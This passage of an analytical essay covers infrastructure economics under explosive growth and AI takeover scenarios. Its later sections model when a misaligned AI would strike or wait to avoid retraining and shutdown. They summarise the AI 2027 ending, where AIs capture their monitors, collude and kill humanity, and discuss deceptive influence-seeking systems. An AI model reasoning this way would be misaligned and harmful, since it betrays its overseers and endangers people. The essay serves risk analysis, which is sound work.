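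The boom would also change earnings. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that an automated economy would still need warehouses but not offices, because nobody would work in them. If demand for storage tripled the warehouse's earnings to $15 million, the owner would keep it after all. An empty office block earns nothing, so its owner should sell once the site and materials are worth more than the cost of demolition. If they are worth less, *S* is negative and the owner would probably abandon the building.

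*S* would not stay fixed either. At these returns, a buyer would pay $20 million for a plot only if they expected to earn about $12 million a year from it or expected its price to rise. If the price rises by a fraction *a* each year, holding the plot costs only (*g* − *a*)*S* a year. Rapid growth therefore doesn't threaten a building on a site that nobody wants to use for anything else.

High returns on other investments would discourage maintenance. Suppose that painting a steel bridge for $1 million today would save $5 million of replacement work in ten years. At a return of 5% a year, compounded continuously, that saving is worth 5e^(−0.5) million, or about $3 million today, which is three times the cost of painting. At 60%, it is worth 5e^(−6) million, or about $12,000. An owner who looked only at returns would then let the bridge rust, but a town council would probably still paint it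 because people have to cross it in the meantime.

Binder expects that early in the boom, industry will shift some of the resources it now uses to replace worn-out equipment into robots, automated factories and chips. Old plants might run harder than ever while their owners stopped renewing them.

### Why waiting protects slow-built assets

High returns also make it expensive to wait for a replacement. If an owner closes a working plant and spends a time *τ* building a better one on the same site, the new plant would have to earn e^(*gτ*) times as much as the old one to make up for the lost earnings, even if construction were free. For a two-year project, that factor is 1.1 at a growth rate of 0.05 and 3.3 at 0.6. If robots could do the job in six months, the factor at the higher rate would fall to 1.35.

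This favours keeping whatever takes longest to replace, such as a dam, a reactor or a route for power lines across hundreds of farms, rather than a shed. It also favours conversion, which saved xAI the time needed to put up walls and saved the planners at Homer City the time needed to get power lines approved and built. As robots and permits became faster, these advantages would shrink, and owners would clear sites that they had previously patched up.

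### How quickly the old stock becomes a small share

After *n* doublings of the capital stock, the original capital makes up only 1/2ⁿ of the total, even if all of it is still intact. After five doublings, its share is about 3%. Five doublings take just under six years at a steady growth rate of 0.6 per year, or about twelve years with Binder's slow first doubling and people consuming half of output.

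Wear would reduce the share further. If nothing were replaced for twelve years, equipment would lose most of its value at the usual rates of depreciation, while buildings would keep most of theirs.

The table shows how much growth the economy would give up by preserving the entire old stock. The figures are deliberately too high, because they assume that old capital contributes nothing to growth and that owners could otherwise turn all of it into new capital without loss.

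| Doublings so far | Old stock as a share of the total | Longest delay from preserving it, at *g* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14 months |
| 2 | 25% | 6 months |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12 weeks |
| 5 | 3.1% | 19 days |
| 10 | 0.1% | 14 hours |

As the economy grows, keeping the old infrastructure comes to delay further growth very little. An economy that had doubled five times could leave every old city, railway and power station standing and reach any given size less than three weeks later than it otherwise would.

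Unfortunately, keeping the old infrastructure would also matter little to the economy. If all of it vanished after five doublings, the new economy would replace the lost capital in the same 19 days, provided it no longer relied on any old part it couldn't make. Owners would then have no strong economic reason to remove or maintain the old infrastructure. Its survival would depend on whether someone with influence still cared about it, perhaps because people lived there.

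The percentages refer to capital, not land. After five doublings, cities and farms would still cover as much land as before, and the new factories and solar panels would need additional land.

### Buildings made to be thrown away

An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life. For nearly all of that life, the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that such an economy should therefore build cheaper things that wear out sooner.

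If a building costs *C* and lasts *L* years, it has to earn *gC*/(1 − e^(−*gL*)) a year to cover its cost and the return that its owner could have had elsewhere. Compare a solid factory with a flimsy one that has the same capacity, using made-up prices:

| | Costs $100 million, lasts 50 years | Costs $50 million, lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Required earnings a year, *g* = 0.05 | $5.4 million | $11.3 million |
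| Required earnings a year, *g* = 0.6 | $60.0 million | $31.6 million |

A solid factory that lasts ten times as long as a thin-walled shed costs half as much per year at today's returns, but nearly twice as much when returns are 60% a year. Builders in an industrial explosion would therefore probably put up many thin-walled sheds and expect to replace them.

Computing equipment already has a short life. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, mainly because it worried that better chips would make the old ones obsolete. Obsolescence is a separate reason not to pay for durability.

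How much this could speed up growth is uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that cheaper capital could raise the growth rate from 0.68 a year to a little under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from structures other than housing. But Binder had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, guess how much engineers could cut the cost of each kind of asset. The guesses aren't based on measurements, and he isn't sure that anyone could achieve cuts that large.

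Some assets can't be built much more cheaply than they already are. A foundation has to bear the load above it, and a transmission cable has to be thick enough for its current. A new power line would therefore need nearly as much metal as an old one, so the old one would still be worth keeping. A solid old factory, by contrast, would compete with new sheds that cost a fraction as much. Power plants may be more likely to be replaced than power lines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes another of Binder's designs, a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour. If it worked, owners would have less reason to keep reviving old reactors.

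An automated economy might revive old methods of production. Over the past seven decades, American companies have replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but tied up more capital for each unit of output. The growth rate that Binder calculates for an economy with free labour has therefore more than halved since 1947. He imagines a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. If robots and computers did the work for about 8% of today's wages, as he estimates, the older mill would be the better investment. Few mills from 1947 are left, so an automated economy would mostly copy their methods in new buildings.

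### When electricity replaced steam

American factories went through a slower replacement a century ago, from steam power to electric motors. In a steam-powered mill, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners built tall mills and packed the machines close together to reduce the power lost to friction. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share passed half around 1919 and was nearly 80% by 1929.

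When factories electrified, many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, the belts and the building. The bigger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange a single-storey factory around the flow of work. The economic historian Paul David attributed part of the delay to old mills that still worked well enough that replacing them wasn't worthwhile. Fast-growing industries electrified sooner because they were already building new plants.

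The keep-or-scrap rule predicts this for an economy with low returns. At a 5% return, a mill was worth keeping if it earned at least a twentieth of what its site and materials would fetch each year, so it made sense for owners to convert the engine and keep the walls for another thirty years. xAI's converted oven factory is a modern equivalent of the mill with one big motor, while the data-centre campuses that developers now build from scratch are like the single-storey plants.

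We can't use electrification to test the rule at a growth rate of 0.6, because no industrial economy has sustained growth that fast. The fast-growing industries come closest to that rate, and they mostly expanded on cheap open land instead of clearing old mills. In textile towns such as Lowell, Massachusetts, many mills stood half empty for decades after the work had moved elsewhere. Developers demolished some and eventually turned others into flats. The remaining mills lasted largely because nobody wanted the land enough to pay for demolition.

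## Could a suddenly powerful AI do without human infrastructure?

In a gradual takeoff, owners keep a power station as long as it earns more than it costs to hold, whereas an AI that suddenly took control would keep it as long as it needed the electricity. Scenarios in which such an AI promptly destroys human infrastructure therefore depend on the AI soon being able to make things, including computers, without a human supply chain.

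Yudkowsky accepts that his argument depends on an AI getting its own manufacturing. Readers suggested that he describe simpler disasters that would kill most people without exotic technology. He rejected these because it would make no sense for an AI to kill the people who keep its computers on before it had its own manufacturing. So he agrees with AI Impacts that an AI would need people at first, but disagrees about how long that would last.

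### Machines that copy themselves

Yudkowsky's usual candidate is molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler made famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined a machine of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms per second, and so copy itself in about 17 minutes. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of these machines, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if their raw materials lasted.

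The copying is essential because one such machine would be too slow to be useful. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single machine working at Drexler's speed would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of it.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review of the research, quotes a version of the scenario in which the machines run on sunlight and build themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. In an older version, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that starts with only an internet connection. It orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories and uses them as crude machines to build better ones. He thought the process might take about a week. The AI needs human laboratories, couriers and electricity only until the first good machines work.

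Bostrom's takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* has four stages, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*. People build an AI that helps to improve itself, the AI takes over that work, it prepares in secret, and finally it acts openly. Bostrom suggests that people might die because the AI destroys their habitat. Its nanotech factories would cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors and computing facilities, "perhaps within days or weeks". He reasons that more matter and energy would help with almost any goal, provided the AI has the technology to turn them easily into something useful. Without that technology, expansion might not be worth the effort.

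### What a factory is worth to fast-growing machines

An AI would value existing industry mainly for the time it saves. That depends on how quickly the AI could build a replacement.

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought describe nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion. Smaller things are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and can take in materials faster. As a rough guide to what is possible, they note that populations of bacteria can double in hours, those of fruit flies in days and those of rats in about six weeks. They consider the animals a better guide than the bacteria, because machines that could rebuild an economy would probably need fairly sophisticated behaviour.

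The table uses five hours for bacteria and three days for fruit flies.

| Doubling time | Time to grow a billionfold | Time saved by starting ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (early robot factories) | 30 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 weeks (rats) | 3.4 years | 20 weeks |
| 3 days (fruit flies) | 3 months | 10 days |
| 5 hours (bacteria) | 6 days | 17 hours |

An AI that has to build robot factories would lose years if it let most of the world's industry collapse. If its machines could double in number every three days, the same loss would set it back ten days. A power station it once relied on would then be worth no more to it than the steel, concrete and land.

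Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to come first, though. They warn that some technologies may not advance much faster until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments. But they allow that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology early, and a destructive sudden takeoff depends on that happening.

They also estimate how far robots could improve along the way. If a twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered humanoid robots at 100 watts each, the planet could support 100 trillion of them, about a billion times as many as manufacturers had made by 2025. If making robots became cheaper with experience at rates seen in other industries, doubling times would fall from a year to a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on moderate ones. Such trends have rarely been tested over a billionfold increase in production, and a single component that stayed expensive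 would end the trend.

### What living cells prove

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that self-copying, solar-powered factories already exist. Algae a thousandth of a millimetre wide can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that link amino acids into whatever protein the genetic instructions specify. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* makes a similar argument about animals, which turn air, energy and simple feed into more animals. If engineered biology can do the same work as Drexler's machines, an AI may not need those machines.

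This is good evidence that machines can copy themselves from simple inputs, which no human factory does, but weaker evidence about how fast they could do it. An alga of that size weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If its descendants doubled every day, they would weigh a tonne after 60 days and a million tonnes after 80. But algae start to shade one another long before that. A pond might gain 10 grams of dry algae per square metre each day, almost regardless of how much it already holds, so once it holds 100 grams per square metre, the next doubling takes ten days.

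At that yield, producing a million tonnes a day takes about 100,000 square kilometres of pond, roughly the area of Iceland. Even an industry made of cells must spread over more of the Earth's surface to keep growing quickly.

### The dispute over diamond

Yudkowsky thinks engineered machines could far outdo cells. Evolution can only reach designs through a series of small improvements, whereas an engineer can change several parts at once. Proteins keep their shape largely through weak attractions, which he compares to static cling, while strong bonds hold a diamond together throughout. He sees little reason to think enzymes couldn't make diamond if somebody worked out how to design them.

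*re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, by the pseudonymous writer bhauth, says this gets the chemistry wrong. Diamond grows through highly reactive intermediate molecules, which form only under extreme conditions. Containing those conditions takes large equipment, so a microscopic machine couldn't do it.

Each carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four others, and the fourth bond is the hardest to form. Many of the reactions that join carbon atoms go through a temporary double bond, but an atom already fixed to three neighbours can't form one, so the fourth has to attach by a route that takes much more energy. One reader objected that enzymes routinely join carbon atoms, for example when they make fats. After some discussion he agreed that diamond would be very hard for enzymes to make, although he could still think of a few routes that might work.

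The objection is strong against enzymes that make diamond in water, but weaker against Drexler's designs, which work in a vacuum. An AI might not need diamond anyway. Another reader pointed out that solar collectors don't have to be taller than the trees if the machines have already consumed the forest.

Reviews of molecular manufacturing have been cautious. In 2006 the US National Academies concluded that the error rates and speed of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted", according to the encyclopedia entry *K. Eric Drexler*. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* expects that the technology, if created, could make weapons cheaply with an extremely small manufacturing base. But it says that it is highly uncertain whether self-copying machines are possible, and that somebody would have to design them deliberately.

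Errors matter because a population of machines grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one working copy. Suppose that a machine has *n* atoms, that it misplaces each atom with probability *p*, and that any mistake ruins the copy. A copy then works with probability of about e^(−*np*). A machine that makes *m* copies before it wears out starts a growing population only if

*m* e^(−*np*) > 1, or *p* < ln(*m*)/*n*

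A self-copying machine that has a billion atoms and makes ten copies of itself can tolerate at most about two mistakes per billion atoms. At one mistake per million, practically no copy would work. Cells cope with mistakes by checking their work, repairing damage and functioning despite many faults. Artificial machines could presumably do the same, but they would also have to copy the equipment for checking and repair.

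### Growing a computer

For an AI, the most important product is the computer it runs on. One commenter on bhauth's post said that sceptics most want evidence that nanotechnology or biotechnology could replace chip plants without huge supply chains or long, expensive experiments.

Ribosomes make only proteins, but some cells also work with harder materials. Diatoms, a kind of alga, build glass shells with patterns only tens of nanometres across, which is close to the scale of a chip's features. But glass is an insulator, and a chip needs silicon with almost no impurities, small amounts of other elements in exactly the right places, and billions of metal connections. Nobody has shown that cells or molecular machines can produce one.

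An AI might instead run on something like a brain, grown in vats that robots look after. Brains grow from food, and a human one runs on about 20 watts. However, a human brain takes years to mature, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors in a chip can switch billions of times. The AI would also have to translate itself into a form that could run on living tissue, with no earlier attempt to learn from.

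An AI could therefore stop needing some human infrastructure long before it stopped needing the rest. If it could grow fuel and building materials but not chips, it could do without most mines and oil wells, though it would still have to protect chip plants and their suppliers.

### How long the experiments would take

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that building self-copying machines would take focused physical research that only leading human-run laboratories could do today. Some participants in the debate guess that this research would take at least a year. Yudkowsky and Soares agree on their companion page that an AI would have to run experiments, but in *If Anyone Builds It* they doubt that these would delay a superintelligence much.

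Much depends on how many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A hundred successive week-long rounds of experiments take almost two years, even if the AI controls every laboratory in the world, because more laboratories help within a round but don't reduce the number of rounds. A better researcher might learn enough from each round to need only ten, and finish in ten weeks.

AlphaFold 2 shows that AI can replace a great deal of laboratory work, since it predicts in minutes protein shapes that might once have taken a student years to determine. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over half a century. No comparable collection exists for machines that assemble other machines atom by atom. Go was even easier for AI to learn, because the program could play itself millions of times under exact rules and losing did no harm.

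*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts more generally that a large gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. He points out that brain size grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth gave no animal anything like human control over nature. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing people to a person facing a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant facing a mouse might be a closer comparison.

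A week seems far too short to build a first working system, since shipping and testing one batch of molecules could take most of that time. Living cells copy themselves, so it is hard to argue that self-copying factories are impossible, but nobody knows how many failed attempts it would take to get from today's biotechnology to a factory that makes computers.

### The first year with self-copying machines

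Suppose the AI succeeds after three months of experiments, and its machines then double in number every three days. During those three months it needs laboratories, deliveries and steady electricity, so it has a strong reason to keep human infrastructure working normally.

The new industry would be tiny at first. Starting from one gram, it reaches a million tonnes after 40 doublings, or 120 days, in the AI's seventh month. The world makes that much steel in about five hours. Ten more doublings take another month and bring the total to a billion tonnes. For most of the year, then, the world might look much as it did before.

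Sunlight would then limit the machines' growth. Separating a kilogram of carbon from the oxygen in carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules, and an average square metre of the Earth's surface receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight a day. If the machines put a fifth of that into making carbon, each square metre would yield about 0.3 kilograms in three days. To keep doubling every three days, the machines could therefore have a mass of only about 0.3 kilograms per square metre, so a billion tonnes of them would need an area the size of India. With the 1% efficiency typical of plants, they would need twenty times that area.

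The Sahara could easily hold the first billion tonnes, so no one would have to clear a city. At the same growth rate, the machines would cover the whole planet, including the oceans, about three weeks later. Bostrom's "days or weeks" is physically possible for thin solar collectors if they are as efficient as good solar panels and nothing interrupts them. His reactors and rocket launchers would need much more material per square metre.

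The AI would have little use for most human buildings as raw material. People have made about 1.1 trillion tonnes of things, mostly from concrete, gravel and brick, and the Earth's crust weighs over 20 million times as much. Machines built mainly from carbon could get it from the air. Timber, plastic, asphalt, coal and oil would still save them energy, because the carbon in these materials has already been separated from oxygen, so a wooden house or a fuel depot might be worth taking before a concrete dam. Bridges and cables would also be a far richer source of metal than ore.

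The larger reason to remove infrastructure would be the land under it. Wheat fields and suburbs occupy sunlit ground that the AI could use for solar collectors. Covering farmland with them would destroy the harvest even if the AI had no interest in the farm. The AI would probably abandon the old grid and data centres once its new computers worked, then take their sites when its expansion reached them. This assumes that the AI wants to keep growing and has no reason to leave room for people.

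An AI with GiveWell's small manufacturing base might need neither human infrastructure nor the land under it. According to the same entry on *K. Eric Drexler*, Drexler has argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines that could run out of control. A factory that makes chips from ordinary chemicals could free an AI from its suppliers while taking up no more room than a warehouse.

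### The first year without them

Suppose the AI becomes just as capable, just as suddenly, but has no new way of making things. On its first day in control, it depends on the same power stations, chip plants and workers as the day before. Yudkowsky has rejected the idea that a moderately clever AI could rebuild a collapsed economy with today's robots, although he expects that a superintelligence could. Even for a superintelligence, preventing the collapse would be much easier than rebuilding afterward.

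In the first weeks, the AI would need money and influence. It could earn money, steal it, or break into the computers that control it. It could then hire, persuade, bribe or threaten people, often without their knowing whom they worked for. Its most urgent projects would probably be securing electricity for its own data centres and preventing anyone from building a rival AI. To prevent rivals, it might close or seize some data centres, so not all infrastructure would be safe.

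An AI that paid human workers would have to keep a large part of the economy running, because a transformer engineer will work for wages only if the wages can buy food, housing and transport. If Cotra's guess is right and the AI would need tens of millions of workers, it would have to maintain something close to a normal society.

Forcing people to work would save some wages, but the forced workers and their guards would still need to eat. Force would work especially badly in a chip plant, where an angry technician could pass off sabotage as an ordinary fault. Persuasion might be cheaper, since an AI that kept the electricity running, cured some diseases and paid well could find plenty of willing workers.

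By the second half of the year, the AI might have opened its first new robot factories, but the shortage of gear units would probably still leave it with far too few robots to replace its human workers. So after twelve months, people would still run most mines, power grids and chip plants. Some equipment might be in better condition than before, because the AI would have strong reasons to stock spare transformers and trim the trees beside its power lines.

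If a weakly superhuman AI needed mines, factories and ships, its building projects would be easier to notice. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggests that people might then get "two or three shots" at aligning AI with human goals, but might get no second chance if the AI could grow its own computers in a closet.

If a sudden takeoff happened in the next few years, the AI would probably depend on human infrastructure at first, since nobody has a self-copying factory or enough robots to replace the workforce. The AI could use human laboratories and electricity to look for such a technology. If it found one after eleven months, it would no longer need to preserve the power grid.

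## When would a hostile AI act, and what would the struggle damage?

A misaligned AI that still needs human industry has to decide when to turn against the people who run that industry. If it acts early, power stations and chip plants may shut down because their operators have stopped working. If it waits until robots can do the work, its developers may retrain it or shut it down, or a rival AI with different goals may take control first.

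One reply to the dependence argument is that the AI could act before it has its own chip plants, as long as it is confident of getting some before its existing chips wear out. It would need a fairly small part of today's infrastructure, and it could divert stocks of fuel and materials from human uses to its own.

The reply is more convincing for chips than for electricity, because an unattended grid would probably fail within days. An AI that acted early would therefore need its own power supply or enough people still willing to run the grid.

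### Now or later

Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning and *k* its chance of having enough industry afterwards to keep going. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability *p* × *k*. Both may rise within a few years, but each year of waiting carries a risk *h* that somebody stops or overtakes it. If it plans to act in *t* years, it succeeds with probability (1 − *h*)ᵗ × *p* × *k*, using the later values of *p* and *k*.

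The numbers below are invented, with a risk of 20% for each year of waiting.

| | Act now | Act in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of still being able to act | 100% | 64% |
| Chance of winning | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of having enough industry afterwards | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of lasting success | 18% | 46% |

This AI should wait. A better chance of winning now wouldn't change that, because even certain victory would bring lasting success only 30% of the time. But if the AI thought it had an 80% chance of securing enough industry after an early victory, acting now would succeed 48% of the time, and it should act. An AI's best choice therefore depends heavily on whether it could get chip plants and power stations working again after winning.

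A higher risk of waiting could also lead the AI to act at once, but in this example the risk would have to exceed 50% a year. At 45% a year, the AI still prefers to wait, and its overall chance of defeating people is 24%. At 55%, it acts at once and has a 60% chance of defeating them. Oversight that makes waiting too risky for the AI, without also making an immediate attempt harder, could therefore provoke one.

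An early attempt is also more likely to ruin everybody. With the numbers in the table, the chance that the AI wins and then can't keep its machines running is 42% if it acts now and 5% if it waits.

In a gradual takeoff, each year's new robots and factories raise *k*, which gives the AI a reason to wait. A sudden takeoff could raise *p* overnight and leave *k* low. The AI might still act immediately if it expected a competing project to produce a similar system within months.

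### Whether to try at all

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks under what conditions an AI would try to take over at all. The AI has to be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it has to consider takeover as an option. It also has to care about outcomes in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. A month-long plan is no help to an AI that only wants to fetch someone coffee within five minutes.

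Such an AI would still compare its best takeover plan with its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith lists five factors in that choice, which fit into a rough calculation:

- *B* is how much the AI values the peaceful alternative.
- *V* is how much it would value the world it took over.
- *C* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- *L* is how bad a failed attempt would be.
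- *q* is its chance of success.

An attempt is worthwhile if *q*(*V* − *C*) − (1 − *q*)*L* > *B*, which gives

*q* > (*B* + *L*)/(*V* − *C* + *L*)

With invented values of 40 for *B*, 100 for *V*, 10 for *C* and 50 for *L*, the AI needs a 64% chance of success. If damage to industry during the struggle would reduce *V* to 60, the AI would need a 90% chance. If *V* fell below 50, the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile even if success were certain.

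Carlsmith makes the same point by noting that you might be glad to receive a peaceful, prosperous kingdom as a gift, but not want it if you first had to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. The prospect of wrecked infrastructure can therefore deter an AI, unless its machines could rebuild everything in a few weeks.

He thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI could ignore the consequences of failure, avoid any method it disliked and choose a plan that left the world intact. A weaker AI would face trade-offs and might settle for a decent peaceful alternative. For example, it could earn money online and quietly pay for its own servers, which would give it an interest in keeping human society going.

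Developers could also try to make cooperation more attractive by rewarding an AI for its help. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubts that this would work on an AI capable enough to help people build a safe superintelligence. People would have to check the AI's work to reward it fairly, and the commenter isn't optimistic about any existing proposal for checking it. The objection is serious for work that people can't verify, because an AI probably wouldn't value a reward highly if it expected people to misjudge what it had done.

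### How one party could pull ahead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one party could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, even in a gradual takeoff where many companies and governments would have capable AI. He thought that a country with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could have beaten them all during the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and technology companies often have leads that long.

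In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of this argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the world discovers 100 important ideas a year, a thirty-year lead means having 3,000 ideas that nobody else has, and a company's one-year lead means having 100. If discovery becomes ten times faster, 3,000 ideas are a three-year lead, and the company's 100 ideas are a lead of only about five weeks. To keep a one-year lead, the company would have to hoard new ideas ten times as fast, which is difficult if most progress is public.

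Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage is plausible if a single company does about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff that lasts several years. The company wouldn't have to win a war against its government, because it might gain control through lobbying and some trickery. He usually imagines that the company's own AIs have already taken over the company.

The leading AI companies' current leads look too short for his original argument. AI 2027, a detailed scenario he published with several colleagues in 2025, assumed that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, their own review of the forecasts, found that the top American companies were at most about two months apart.

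AIs that cooperate don't need a lead over one another before acting against people. If they ran much of the economy and the armed forces, their combined power relative to that of all people would matter more than any one AI's lead. Companies that had kept up with their competitors might then find their own AIs working with the others against people.

### The race ending of AI 2027

In the "race" ending, one of two in AI 2027, an American company's oversight committee votes 6–4 in late 2027 to keep using an AI despite signs that it is misaligned. The AI designs a more capable successor that serves the first AI's interests instead of the company's. By December the successor might be able to seize power openly, but people could probably still switch it off, so it instead makes itself indispensable to officials and undermines the systems that monitor it.

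In 2028 the AI convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and China's AI makes the same case to Beijing about the US. Both countries open special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs come to build the factories for very high pay, taking detailed instructions from the AI through phones and glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

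The two countries end their arms race in 2029 by replacing their AIs with a single, jointly designed one. In fact, the two misaligned AIs have struck a deal to avoid fighting each other, and the new one inherits their goals. Most people now live on a generous basic income. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it expands around the places where people live. Then the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans have become too much of an obstacle.

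People consent to the industrial growth at every stage and do much of the early building themselves. The AI waits two and a half years after it might first have seized power, because its industry keeps growing and, having captured its own monitors, it runs little risk by waiting. It then takes political control within hours. There is almost no fighting, so the factories and power stations are nearly undamaged.

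The scenario's robot figures are ambitious. A million a month is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière considered plausible for humanoids by the end of 2030, and the scenario reaches that rate two years earlier. But it counts robots of many kinds and assumes that a superintelligence converts existing factories to make them.

The team behind the scenario has since found that AI is progressing more slowly than the scenario described. In February 2026 it put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's, on measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, it calculated that a takeoff to superintelligence at this pace would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a leading company would rather keep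 its AI than its human software engineers by mid-2027. These forecasts exclude non-technical causes of delay, such as government restrictions.

If the whole scenario ran at 75% of its original speed, the killings would move from mid-2030 to early 2032. But the graded forecasts were about AI, and nobody can yet grade the ones about factories. According to the same evaluation, China had apparently not merged its AI projects or begun the all-out effort that the scenario described for mid-2026. Without that rivalry, governments might be slower to hand industry and weapons over to AI.

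### If people fought back

The takeover in AI 2027 does little damage because nobody resists in time. If people recognised the danger earlier, they would probably try to disconnect the data centres running the AI, and officials in the scenario do prepare an emergency shutdown system.

If the AI ran in a few known buildings, operators could cut the power to those buildings and leave the surrounding towns connected. If it had spread copies across ordinary commercial servers, people might have to switch off computers that hospitals, banks and power companies also used. Data centres with their own generators, like those Texas developers have been planning, would keep running after the grid operator disconnected them. People would then have to enter or attack the buildings, which would be much more destructive than cutting the power.

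A shutdown also becomes more damaging during a gradual takeoff. In an economy like today's, most mines and power stations could run without the newest AI, because people ran them without it a few years ago. After a decade of automation, firms might have forgotten how to work without AI. Switching it off would then stop deliveries of food and fuel too, so a government might hesitate until it was too late.

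States could do serious damage to one another before any AI tried to take power. In AI 2027, the White House asks for plans to attack Chinese data centres in case it loses its lead, and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, whose chip plants supply more than 80% of American AI chips. Neither attack takes place in the scenario, but both plans target the assets that would take longest to replace. A war that destroyed Taiwan's plants would slow AI development in every country and would also deprive a misaligned AI of those plants.

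Armies also destroy things they value to keep an enemy from using them. In 1941 Soviet troops blew up part of the Dnieper dam as German forces approached, and the Germans damaged it again when they retreated in 1943.

The balance of power therefore affects how much would survive. An AI with an overwhelming advantage could win before people did much damage, while a long struggle between evenly matched sides could wreck assets that both needed. Two evenly matched AIs might prefer to bargain, as they do in AI 2027, if they could trust each other to keep the agreement.

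### Failures that spread

Christiano describes a more chaotic end to a gradual takeoff in the second part of *What failure looks like*. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence, because seeming helpful is a good way to gain more influence. At first these systems provide useful services, and their occasional failures attract attention but don't bring down anything essential. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have less to gain by cooperating.

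Christiano expects the collapse to begin when society is already under strain, perhaps from a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would respond badly, and their failures would push others into conditions their training never covered. Frightened people would make mistakes too, and the disturbance would spread. Unlike an ordinary industrial accident, this would leave people still facing powerful AI systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

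Dependence could make such a cascade much larger. Suppose each failure causes an average of *m* further failures. If *m* is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *m*) failures in total, counting the original.

| Further failures caused by each one, *m* | Total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

When *m* is above 1, the cascade can keep growing, like a nuclear chain reaction in uranium. Connecting more systems raises *m*, and so does the strain of a war. Operators who can run a water plant by hand lower it, because they keep the failure from spreading. Christiano doubts that people could withstand such a cascade without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines.

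How much infrastructure this would destroy depends on whether the failures are accidents. One reader of Kokotajlo's review pictured transport and electricity going haywire. Kokotajlo has in mind something closer to a coup, in which powerful AIs decide together to replace the old order with one they prefer. AIs carrying out a coup would try to contain failures that hurt them, and would want the power stations to keep working. Accidental failures would have no such limit. The two could also combine, since AIs might take advantage of a breakdown they hadn't planned.

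Christiano also allows for a takeover with no obvious catastrophe. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it. If they then turned to the police or the bureaucracy and found the same thing, the AIs would already have taken control without damaging infrastructure such as bridges and substations.

### What each side would want intact

People would mainly want to protect what keeps them alive, while an AI would want to protect what it needs to run and reproduce, along with whatever its human workers needed.

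| Asset | People resisting an AI | An AI that still depends on human industry |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres running the AI | Switched off or captured | Intact |
| Power grid | Intact, except for lines to those data centres | Intact |
| Chip plants | Intact if possible, but able to do without them for a time | Intact, with their skilled staff |
| Robot factories | Under human control | Intact and expanding |
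| Ports and railways | Intact | Intact |
| Farms, water systems and housing | Intact | Intact where its workers live |

Both sides want most of the infrastructure intact, so each has a reason to limit the fighting and can also threaten to damage something the other needs. An AI could threaten to black out a city, but it would have to spare its own electricity supply and the workers who maintained it. People could threaten to shut down the whole grid, but the AI might not believe them, because they would also be cutting off their own water and hospitals.

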